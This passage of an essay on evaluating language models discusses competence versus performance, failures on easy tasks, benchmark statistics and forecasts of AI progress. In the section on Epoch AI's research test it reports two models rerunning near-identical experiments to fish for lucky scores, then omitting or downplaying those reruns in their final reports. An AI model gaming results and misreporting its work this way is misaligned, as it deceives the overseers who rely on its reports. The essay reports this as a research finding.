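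In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles without outside help. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded at the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5 Pro failed at that level but did better than the others on logic problems and Checker Jumping. The researchers argue that genuine reasoning would decline gradually, so an abrupt collapse is a sign of pattern matching. But they also give the formula for compounding errors, which predicts a steep fall in accuracy for any solver that sometimes makes mistakes.

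No published test of this kind includes the strongest models of late 2026. They would probably get further than the models tested, and each of them could write the short program that solves the puzzle for any number of disks.

### Performance, competence and fair comparison

The two sides in this dispute mostly agreed about what the models had written but disagreed about what it implied. The distinction between performance and competence addresses this problem. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew it in 1965 to separate what speakers know about their language from what they happen to say. The psychologist Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied it to machines and asked when a strange failure reflects a deep difference from people and when it reflects only a superficial one.

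In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. The definition leaves out the word "knowledge", so researchers can apply it to a model without deciding whether the model knows anything.

Millière and Rathkopf argue that AI researchers are quick to suspect a language model of succeeding without competence, but almost always ignore the possibility that it failed despite being competent. They call the result anthropocentric bias, or holding models to human standards without good reason, and describe two forms of it.

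One form, auxiliary oversight, is to assume that a failure always shows a missing ability, when something incidental to that ability may have caused the failure. The task may make an extra demand. For example, a model may assign a higher probability to "every child has studied" than to "every child have studied", but do worse when asked which of two numbered sentences is better English. A limit on computation, such as too little room for intermediate steps, can also cause failure. So can interference inside the model. Small networks trained on a kind of addition have learned a general method while memorized answers still disrupted their output.

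Their example of an unfair comparison concerns nested sentences. In "The dogs that the girl by the boats feeds are hungry", "feeds" has to agree with "girl" and "are" with "dogs", despite the nouns in between. Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people handled difficult sentences of this type better than language models did. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given no introduction to the task.

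Andrew Lampinen repeated the test in 2023 with a few examples in the prompt to stand in for the training. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than any the people had seen. A few examples could hardly have taught a model English grammar, so the original gap came at least partly from the unequal preparation. Lampinen's result does not show that the models process the sentences as people do, but comparing their performance doesn't require that.

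The other form of bias, mechanistic chauvinism, is to deny that a system is competent because its method isn't the human one. A model with an unfamiliar but general method of adding can add, unlike one that has only memorized a table of sums and fails on any sum outside it. Likewise, a model that solves grid puzzles with unintended rules is competent as long as those rules keep working. It would also be a mistake to dismiss the million-move solution just because people don't solve puzzles by voting on every move. A better reason for caution is that the researchers had divided up the task.

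One could object that human thought is the right yardstick because people are our only clear example of thinking with language. Millière and Rathkopf accept human thought as a place to start looking, but not as a condition that every competent system has to meet.

Evaluators also often overestimate people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term for scoring other systems against an inflated picture of human ability. The Guardian's headline is an example. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks whether it is fair to excuse people's mistakes as slips while counting a model's mistakes against it. A tester can excuse incidental errors for both or count errors against both, but needs a reason to treat people and models differently.

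### When the test is to blame

If defenders of the models can blame any failure on the test, no result can count against a claim of competence. The phrase "under ideal conditions" makes this easy, because someone can always say that the conditions were not ideal enough. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats reading too much into success and dismissing an ability too quickly as opposite errors, and someone determined to avoid one can easily commit the other.

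Millière and Rathkopf call a demand incidental only if it makes performance worse and is independent of the ability being tested. The second condition can be hard to judge. One dispute was about models that did worse at completing letter patterns when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Defenders of the models blamed the need to count positions, which models did badly at the time. But people have to keep track of positions too, and whether that is part of reasoning by analogy depends on how one defines the ability.

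The first condition is easier to check, because a tester can remove the supposed obstacle and see whether the score rises. The Tower of Hanoi experiments did this several times, with mixed results. The length limit is a valid excuse for failures at 15 disks, and a model can't be faulted at all for failing to solve impossible river crossings. But Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed at eight disks when asked for only a few moves at a time, so the length of the answer was not what stopped it. Anyone who still believes the model has the ability has to name another obstacle, predict what removing it will do, and give up the claim if several predictions fail.

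The help must also not provide the ability that the test is meant to measure. A worked example can show a model what kind of answer to give, but an example with the same solution gives the answer away. Supplying the strategy is fair if the test measures execution, but not if it measures planning. A good check is to give the same help to a system known to lack the ability. If that system also passes, the test no longer measures the ability when the help is given.

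Repeated attempts distinguish lapses from missing abilities less reliably here than they did on elementary questions. Looking eight moves ahead corrected many of o4-mini's most persistent errors in Checker Jumping, so an error that recurs every time doesn't necessarily mean that the ability is missing.

Millière and Rathkopf say the most direct method is to examine the model's internal workings and see whether the failure comes from the parts that produce its successes or from something else that interferes with them. They add that a mechanism found inside a network may contribute little to the network's behavior, so researchers also have to show that it affects the answers.

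An ability that appears only under special conditions is valuable to users who can supply those conditions. A company that needs a million correct steps can pay for the votes or ask for a program. But a user who simply asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for the moves with eight disks would probably have got a wrong list, whatever the model could do under other conditions.

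## Easy tasks that the strongest models still get wrong

The Tower of Hanoi results are weak evidence about easy tasks, because listing 255 moves without a mistake may be hard for people too. But almost any adult can count the letters in a word or the mugs in a photograph. When a model gets a question like that wrong, the difficulty of the task doesn't explain the error, so the model either lacks the ability or uses it unreliably.

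### Letters in "strawberry"

In 2024, many people posted screenshots of chatbots that counted two r's in "strawberry". The usual explanation is that a language model receives tokens instead of letters. GPT-4's tokenizer could split this word into "str", "aw" and "berry", so a model that answers at once has to recall the spelling of each piece and count the r's before it writes anything.

Tokens can't be the whole cause, because GPT-4 correctly spelled almost all the single-token words that McCoy and colleagues gave it. In 2024, Tairan Fu and colleagues found that models generally recognized the letters in a word but miscounted those that occurred more than once. Models count better when they spell the word out first, and reasoning models can do this unprompted. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, the coded message in one of its demonstrations read "There are three r's in strawberry,"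 a reference to the joke.

One famous question is weak evidence about easy questions in general. In a study that *Nature* published the same month, Lexin Zhou and colleagues gave models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families additions, anagrams, questions about geography and science, and tasks that involved rearranging information, and they estimated how hard each item was for people. Items that people find easy were mostly easier for the models too. But the researchers found no range of easy items that the models always got right, so a user couldn't rule out errors by giving GPT-4 only simple work. Newer models had improved more on hard items than on easy ones, and they often gave wrong answers where older ones had given no answer.

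### How Google DeepMind chose its questions

Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind released on November 24, 2026, tests 18 current models for the same kind of error. Its name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert questions. The new exam has 544 questions in 136 families. Each family has a "seed" question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

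Kelly and colleagues collected 500 questions from model errors shared widely on X and Reddit, public lists of failures, and elementary exams. They sorted these into 23 narrow skills and wrote new seed questions for each skill, making sure each seed tested only that skill. They then asked five models from earlier in 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each seed question four times, and dropped the question if all 20 answers were right.

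Reviewers then applied three "virality criteria". A question had to be easy to explain, and a person had to be able to answer it without special knowledge. It also had to have "shock value", meaning that a leading model's failure had to look "logically absurd" given the model's other abilities. The researchers ended up with 321 seeds, and the exam included 136 families.

A question can meet the requirement that a model fail even if all five models nearly always answer it correctly. If each model were right 98 percent of the time, at least one of the 20 answers would still be wrong about a third of the time, since 1 − 0.98^20 = 0.33. So some seeds may have qualified because the weakest model gave a single wrong answer.

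The search for shock value limits the conclusions more. Because the researchers were looking for failures that conflict with the human order of difficulty, finding many of them is no evidence that such failures are common. The exam shows that these failures exist in the strongest models, and it is useful for comparing models. But it can't measure how often a model gets an ordinary easy question wrong, which is what users would most like to know. For the best models, that rate is presumably lower than the 2 to 4 percent they got wrong on this exam.

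### Solving a question once and solving it every time

Two measures with confusingly similar names describe how a model does over repeated attempts. Pass@k is the share of tasks it solves at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share it solves in all k. If a model has the same chance p of being right on every attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k.

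If a model has a 60 percent chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts (pass@4) is 97 percent, and its chance of succeeding all four times (pass^4) is 13 percent. A developer could advertise this model as solving nearly everything, while a customer could call it useless. Pass@k is the right measure for a programmer whose software can pick out a working program from several, and pass^k is the right one for anyone who uses each answer unchecked. Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 in a study of customer service agents, in which GPT-4o completed fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks on all eight attempts.

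Even a small error rate adds up. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, roughly the average of the top five in Google's exam, gets four independent answers in a row right with probability

0.97^4 = 0.885,

and sixteen in a row with probability

0.97^16 = 0.61.

The exam's main measure is the share of families that a model passes consistently, and the top five models averaged 85.8 percent. Passing a family takes sixteen right answers, four for each of its four questions, as Faisal explains. The average is close to the figure for four attempts, but because a pass takes sixteen, it does not support the conclusion that the models slip at random 3 percent of the time. The scores also rule out the possibility that a pass takes only four right answers. If a pass took one attempt at each question, a model with a 3 percent error rate could fail at most 12 percent of the families, even if no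 two errors fell in the same family, whereas the top five failed 14.2 percent on average.

The right comparison for 85.8 percent is therefore 61 percent. The models did much better than that, so their errors can't have been independent. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18 models, was right 97.8 percent of the time on a single try. If its errors had been scattered at random, it would have passed 70 percent of families, but it passed 92.4 percent.

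A rough count indicates that Astra got most of its problem questions wrong nearly every time. It answered each of 544 questions six times, and about 72 of its 3,264 answers were wrong. It lost the equivalent of about ten families, so there were about seven wrong answers for each family lost. In most families where a strong model failed at all, it failed only one of the four questions, and six attempts at one question can produce at most six errors.

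Astra answered correctly 16 times in a row in more than nine out of ten families, though no model did so in all of them. The press has sometimes made this result sound worse than it was. Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026), which relays a report by the news site The Decoder, states that not even Astra can answer correctly 16 times in a row.

The other models' scores varied widely. Google's own Gemini 4 Carbon ranked fifth, passing 80.5 percent of the families. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7 percent, and the weakest model passed 18.6 percent.

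The top five models each solved every family at least once, and Kelly and colleagues treat this measure as the upper limit of a model's capability. But the measure is very lenient, since even the weakest model reached almost 99 percent. A model that can't count mugs and guesses at random from six plausible numbers has a 52 percent chance of being right at least once in four attempts, and a 95 percent chance in sixteen. The leading models' high scores on a single try are much better evidence that they have the abilities being tested.

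In *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, Rojas (2026) points out that errors compound in any job with many steps, as they did in the long lists of moves. A model that gets each step right 97 percent of the time would fail just over half of all 23-step jobs. However, ordinary steps should go wrong less often than questions chosen because a model had failed them.

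Because the errors recur, asking the same question again is a poor way to catch them. Voting among repeated answers made it possible to solve a million-move Tower of Hanoi puzzle, but it wouldn't help much with a question that a model gets wrong five times out of six. A reworded question or a second photograph would probably be a better check, since the models usually got the other three questions in a family right.

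### How people did

Faisal reports that people also made mistakes on the test, with human raters averaging 90.8 percent on a single attempt. Four raters answered each seed question in the final set, and at least three got it right. If the average covers the same questions, more than a third of them had one rater who answered incorrectly.

The best models were right more often than the average rater, even though the researchers chose questions that models had failed and kept only those that nearly all the raters had passed. The models don't miss more of these easy questions than people do, but it is strange which ones they miss. A rater who miscounts has probably looked too quickly and would notice the mistake on a second look, whereas Astra usually makes the same mistake again.

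The raters' 90.8 percent is for one attempt, so there is no human score to compare with the models' 85.8 percent for whole families. Someone who made random mistakes as often as the raters did would get sixteen answers in a row right only 21 percent of the time. Real people would surely do better, because they'd remember their earlier answers and find some questions easier than others. But it is still an assumption that people would be perfectly consistent on these questions.

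### Pictures, longer reasoning and clocks

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31 percent of all wrong answers and miscounted objects in another 23 percent, according to Rojas. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word. The answer is green, yellow, white, blue, blue. A person can look at each word and count to three, but a model has to connect the letters' order, position and color correctly for all five words.

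Picture questions led to at least about twice as many errors per question as text questions did. They also made up 316 of the 544 questions, or 58 percent, so they would have accounted for most of the errors even if both types had the same error rate. The overall share of 73 percent therefore depends on how many picture questions the researchers included.

Longer reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols. According to Techkoll, more computing time does not solve the problem, but Kelly and colleagues did find some gains with pictures. A likely reason for the difference is that software converts each picture only once, before the model starts reasoning. If the result doesn't record whether a faint wisp of steam belongs to the third mug or the fourth, later reasoning can't recover it. With "strawberry", by contrast, the model had already learned the spelling and only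 needed to write it out.

The models also had to work without code or web search. That is fair for measuring what a model can do by itself, but some chatbots can run a program to crop and enlarge part of a picture, so their users might see fewer of these errors.

Reading an analog clock is another visual skill that people learn in childhood, and for a while leading models did far worse at it than at anything in Google's exam. In September 2025, Alek Safar published ClockBench, a set of 180 clocks, some with unusual faces. The best of 11 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 13.3 percent of them correctly, compared with 89.1 percent for people. Models had trouble locating the hands, but when they read a clock correctly, they could usually answer questions that required calculation, such as what the time would be in another time zone. In spring 2026, Stanford University's AI Index reported a best score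 of about 50 percent. Both figures predate the strongest models of late 2026, which may well score higher.

Unreliable use of an ability can't easily explain a score of 13 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro could certainly have explained how to read a clock, but it evidently couldn't see the hands well enough to read one.

### Tests that models have overtaken

Models can now answer most of the text questions that they all used to get wrong. SimpleBench is a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and verbal traps, which its designers meant to be easy for anyone with a high school education. In one of the public examples, someone puts ice cubes into a frying pan while an egg is frying, and the question is how many whole cubes are left after three minutes. The answer is zero because the ice has melted, but the numbers in the question make it look like an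 arithmetic problem. The car-wash question contains the same kind of trap.

In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview scored about 42 percent on SimpleBench, while people averaged 83.7 percent. The benchmark's designers wrote in the title of its web page that everyday human reasoning "still surpasses" the leading models, but they have since crossed out those two words. They have also crossed out a later statement that people outperformed every model tested, including Claude Fable, then the top model at 81.9 percent.

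The human average comes from only nine people. If their scores typically differed from the average by ten points, the average would be uncertain by about three points either way, so Claude Fable's score was already indistinguishable from it. We therefore can't tell exactly when models overtook people. But the rise from 42 to more than 80 percent is far too large for the small sample to matter.

The same has happened with tests that require more than a single answer. ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's grid puzzles, consists of small, unfamiliar games in which the player must discover the goal by exploring. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra still lost about one family in thirteen in Google's exam.

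SimpleBench lost its claim partly because its questions stayed the same while the models improved. To avoid this, Google is holding a public contest until December 15, with $50,000 in prizes, for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. Rojas expects the winning entries to shape later versions of the exam. Google also keeps 432 of the 544 questions private so that developers can't train on them. These measures will keep the exam useful for comparing models. But if the designers keep replacing solved questions with unsolved ones, the exam will always contain easy questions that models fail, and its scores over the years won't measure whether such questions are becoming rarer.

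### Ability or consistency

On easy questions, the strongest models now fall short mostly in consistency. A model that correctly answers 97 percent of questions chosen because models get them wrong can count objects, follow instructions and read signs. Astra's inconsistency was mostly across questions that a person would regard as practically the same, as with the altered word problems that caused errors in earlier models. When asked the same question again, it tended to repeat its answer, right or wrong.

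A model that fails a question nearly every time may lack a very narrow ability, such as counting mugs when the steam is faint, and the scores don't rule this out. But people have failures of this kind too. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to people who have seen the drawing many times. Nobody concludes that people can't compare lengths, because they do it well nearly everywhere else. The leading models' record on the other questions in each family similarly supports the view that they have the broader ability. Their record with clocks in 2025 didn't, because they misread most of the clocks they were shown.

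Someone deciding whether to use a model for simple work can easily discover that it lacks an ability. A few trials with different clocks would have been enough to rule out Gemini 2.5 Pro. Isolated failures are much harder to find in advance. A company might want a model to count the items in 10,000 photographs of its shelves, and the model might get 1 percent of them wrong. Testing it on a few hundred similar photographs would give a fair estimate of the error rate, but wouldn't reveal which of the 10,000 it would get wrong.

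## Forecasts of AI progress and the human order of difficulty

Forecasters can't test models that don't exist yet, so they depend more than people assessing current models do on a general idea of which abilities come first. An obvious guide is how hard people find different tasks. Dreyfuss and Raux found that ordinary users project human difficulty onto AI, and forecasters who did the same would expect machines to take longest to master the tasks people find hardest.

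A wrong forecast is good evidence that the forecaster relied on the human order of difficulty only if the forecaster gave that as a reason. Otherwise, an error in the expected direction is consistent with that explanation but doesn't establish it. Many errors have more ordinary causes, such as a wrong guess about how fast models would improve or how much companies would spend on them.

### Chess and the skills of a one-year-old

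In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote that a program might one day beat everyone at chess, but that it would have general intelligence and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather discuss poetry. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and could only play chess.

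Hofstadter had already changed his mind in 1996, when Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realized it didn't. He added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but that a machine could play well without deep thinking, just as a plane flies without flapping its wings.

Hofstadter's 1979 prediction relied on the human-profile assumption. He based his prediction of which abilities would appear together on people, who play chess with the same minds they use for everything else.

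The roboticist Hans Moravec described the opposite pattern in *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. His explanation was that seeing and walking feel easy to us only because evolution has refined those skills over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is recent.

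People now call this Moravec's paradox, and often state it as a rule that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI, and vice versa. Used for forecasting, the rule implies that AI will automate scientific research before it can fold clothes. Narayanan argues in Normal Tech's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the rule and that it can't predict which problems will be hard for AI. In his view, it mostly describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on.

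That choice could produce the paradox by itself. Suppose that, of 100 tasks, half are hard for people and half are hard for machines, and that the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated. Then 25 tasks are easy for both, 25 are hard for both, and 50 are easy for one and hard for the other. If researchers ignore the first group as uninteresting and the second as hopeless, every task they discuss will fit the paradox.

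Moravec's examples are enough to show that machines don't have to follow the human order of difficulty, because a few exceptions can refute a general rule. They don't show that machines generally follow the reverse order.

### Forecasts that were too low

Recent forecasts mostly underestimated AI progress. Benjamin Todd, who cofounded the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of predictions, including his own, with what happened (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He found that the general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still predicted too little progress, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

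| What they predicted | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Accuracy on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
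| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's. He had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97 percent only in 2030.

These errors look more like a general underestimate of the speed of AI progress than a result of the human order of difficulty. If that order had caused them, forecasters should have been too pessimistic about tasks that people find hard and accurate or too optimistic about the rest. But they also underestimated revenue and everyday use, which are not tasks that can be ranked by difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes earlier forecasts for three benchmarks. Experts and superforecasters underestimated progress both on competition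 mathematics, which few adults can do, and on questions about long reading passages, which most adults can answer if they have time.

Todd also explains his errors by the speed of progress. Models had started to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. He now regards a rise from 2 to 4 percent as equal to one from 10 to 20. If a score has just risen from 2 to 4 percent, adding two points at each step gives 8 percent two steps later, while doubling gives 16. After he corrected both mistakes in late 2025, his forecasts became more accurate.

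Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, show the effect of a wrong growth rate most clearly. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. At the rate METR had measured by then, a doubling every seven months, it would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models have instead reached up to 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks.

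The time horizon ranks tasks by how long people need for them, so it is based on a human order of difficulty. It is useful because models fail more often at software tasks that take people longer. A forecaster could therefore have used human difficulty to rank these tasks correctly and still have been wrong by a factor of almost four about how far models would get.

### The unsolved problems of mathematics

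Mathematics is a better candidate for a forecasting error caused by the human order of difficulty. In December 2024, a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers included a question about when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054.

OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. The problem is whether the equations that describe fluid flow can break down, and the proof shows that they can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. On November 20, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result, which needs no outside force, according to the mathematician Terence Tao. Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, on the same day, and Williams thinks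 the Navier–Stokes result would otherwise have been huge news. AI had therefore contributed to solving two of the seven problems 28 years before the researchers' median date.

The survey gives a median without the respondents' reasons, so it is consistent with the idea that they followed the human order of difficulty but doesn't show that they did. The same is true of an earlier round in 2023, in which researchers expected AI to be able to install the wiring in a new house well before it solved such a problem. Most people would rank the two tasks in that order, but Moravec's paradox implies the opposite.

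But the researchers had little evidence to use besides human difficulty. Nobody knew what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would require, only that mathematicians had failed to find one since 1859. The researchers could also have forecast a distant date because they expected slow progress. The best models had solved under 2 percent of FrontierMath in November 2024, so anyone who expected that score to rise slowly would have put the Millennium problems decades away, whatever they thought about human difficulty.

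Other forecasts were less clearly wrong. Tetlock and Karger (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, collected predictions from 339 experts. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd gave a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. Events with a 7 percent chance do sometimes happen, so a single surprise can't prove that the estimate was unreasonable, although Todd calls it "woefully off".

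Whether a forecast is right also depends on the exact terms of the question. On the forecasting website Metaculus, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) had a median answer of December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. A solution counts only if the AI works independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof. Alpöge worked with Claude, and journals can take years to review a long proof, so the forecast could still be roughly right.

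Todd did explain his reasoning about mathematics. He had thought there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new insights. In people, the two abilities are closely linked, since almost anyone who can solve the hardest FrontierMath problems does mathematical research. A forecaster who naively assumed the same link in AI would have done better on this question than Todd, who allowed that models might be different.

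Some of what makes research mathematics hard for people is less of an obstacle for a model. In June 2026, a group of mathematicians released the second round of First Proof, a test of 10 research problems. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best system got six or seven right. The models were good at finding obscure references and at trying well-known techniques over and over. One model succeeded with a strategy that the people who wrote the problem had thought of but found too tedious to pursue.

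Persistence costs money, so forecasters also had to guess how much companies would spend on it. Live Science reported that OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem took about 10,000 AI agents 88 hours. That is about 880,000 hours, or a century of continuous work by a single agent. A forecaster could have correctly predicted what one agent could do in 2026 without expecting a company to run 10,000 of them on one problem.

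### From an elementary error to a low ceiling

Some critics explicitly argued that failures on easy tasks show that a model's potential is limited. In June 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* about the Apple puzzles. He pointed out that Herbert Simon had solved the Tower of Hanoi with a program in 1957 and that first-semester AI students solve it routinely. He argued that if expensive models couldn't do the same, models like Claude or o3 had only a remote chance of reaching general intelligence.

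Comparing the models with Simon's program measures them against a machine, but comparing them with students relies on the human order of difficulty. People still disagree about what would count as general intelligence, so Marcus's conclusion may still prove right. But the puzzles were a very misleading guide to what these models would soon do. Less than a year and a half later, a newer version of Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

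Todd also reports that Marcus dismissed a July 2025 forecast of AI's progress in mathematics as "pure fantasy". The forecast came from Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who was one of the few people to get this right. Marcus may have been thinking of elementary errors again, but he gave no reason in that remark.

A similar argument about the economy appears in Princeton CITP's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, which records a discussion between Narayanan and Mitchell. One speaker describes playing rock-paper-scissors with every new chatbot, letting it choose first, and always winning. When asked why the speaker wins, the chatbot answers with something like a talent for reading robot minds, and not with the fact that whoever chooses second can't lose. The speaker gives this lack of common sense as a main reason to doubt that AI will revolutionize the economy.

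Todd finds no large effects on economic output or employment so far, which is consistent with that conclusion. But businesses usually take years to reorganize around a new technology, so slow adoption could explain the lack of large effects even if chatbots had perfect common sense. The speaker's argument is better than merely citing an embarrassing mistake, because the speaker identifies a general weakness, missing the context of a task, that could affect valuable work. A newer model that understands the game would be evidence against the argument.

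### Forecasts that were too high

Forecasters have also expected too much. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), researchers at METR studied 16 programmers who work on large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks that took about two hours each, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most programmers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

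| Estimate | Effect of AI on working time |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterward | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the programmers expected to need 76 minutes with AI but needed 119. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2 to 39 percent more time, so the slowdown may have been small, but a large gain is very unlikely. The economists and machine learning experts knew the details of the study and could earn money for accurate forecasts.

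The experts' reasons aren't known, but earlier experiments had found that AI made programmers 21 to 56 percent faster. Most of those experiments used short, artificial tasks, such as writing a basic web server. The programmers in METR's study had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues think the size of the projects and the programmers' familiarity with them contributed to the slowdown. The AI also missed unwritten knowledge about the code, and the programmers accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions.

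Comparing the AI with a person might have led to a better forecast. Even a brilliant programmer new to such a project would need a lot of explanation at first, and an experienced member might finish a two-hour task faster alone than with the newcomer's help. The experts more likely went wrong by trusting experiments that didn't resemble this work. That mistake is common in forecasting and is unrelated to how hard people find a task.

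The human order of difficulty can't explain the programmers' mistake either. They judged the relative length of their tasks fairly well, since their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times. But they were wrong about the effect of AI, and even after finishing the work they still believed AI had saved them time. Some found the work less tiring with AI, which may have made it seem faster.

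In August 2025, METR began repeating the experiment with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part before needed 18 percent less time with AI, and the new participants needed 4 percent less. The uncertainty ranges of both estimates include a small slowdown. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) calls these results unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back some tasks for this reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

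The true gain was therefore probably larger than the measured one, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models do speed programmers up. The experts may have been roughly right about the tools that came a year or two later, and wrong mainly about timing.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem of withheld tasks by giving every participant the same task. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models. Those using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Because everyone used AI, this pilot shows how much better the newer model was, but not how much time either model saved compared with working without AI.

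### Inventing a training method

AI companies say they are building systems that can do AI research by themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this ability by the research group Epoch AI. Two models had to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared their results with a method from a recent paper that trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper or had internet access. Each could use 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized AI training chips.

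GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5's did not improve performance. Both models repeatedly ran nearly identical experiments so that chance would make a useless method look better. If five runs differ only by luck, the best will be about 1.2 standard deviations above the average. In its notes, Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It barely mentioned the reruns in its final report, and Sol left its own out.

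GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the paper in training, got the highest score by rebuilding part of the human method, but still didn't match it. Fable 5 also fell short, even when the researchers gave it the paper's full text. Many graduate students can reproduce a published method, but almost none could make progress on the Riemann hypothesis, so this failure conflicts with the human order of difficulty.

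It is less clear that anyone's forecast failed because of that order. Epoch didn't compare its result with a dated prediction, so the result contradicts only people who thought models could already do this. It does bear on speculation based on benchmarks. According to Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents have made progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, and some observers concluded that AI would soon be able to improve itself. That inference, like the one from an exam to a job, would be reasonable if made about a person, so the human-profile assumption may have played a part. But optimists could have reached the same conclusion just by extending the trend in benchmark scores.

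The difference between a proof and a training method may have more to do with how easily each can be checked. Software can test each step of a proof and give a definite answer. A training experiment takes hours and gives a score that depends partly on luck, so a model gets less useful feedback, both while it works and when developers train it for such work.

The human standard in this test was also unusually high. Epoch chose a method that had worked well enough to become a paper, while most ideas researchers try don't work. A typical research team with the same computing time might also have found nothing as good. The models' failure to match one successful invention therefore doesn't establish how they compare with an average researcher.

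Models can also speed up research without inventing anything, by writing code and running experiments for people who supply the ideas. METR studied this at Anthropic for 11 weeks, and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarizes the results. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on the choice of benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this. If the estimate is right, forecasters who don't expect faster progress until AI makes discoveries alone will again predict it too late.

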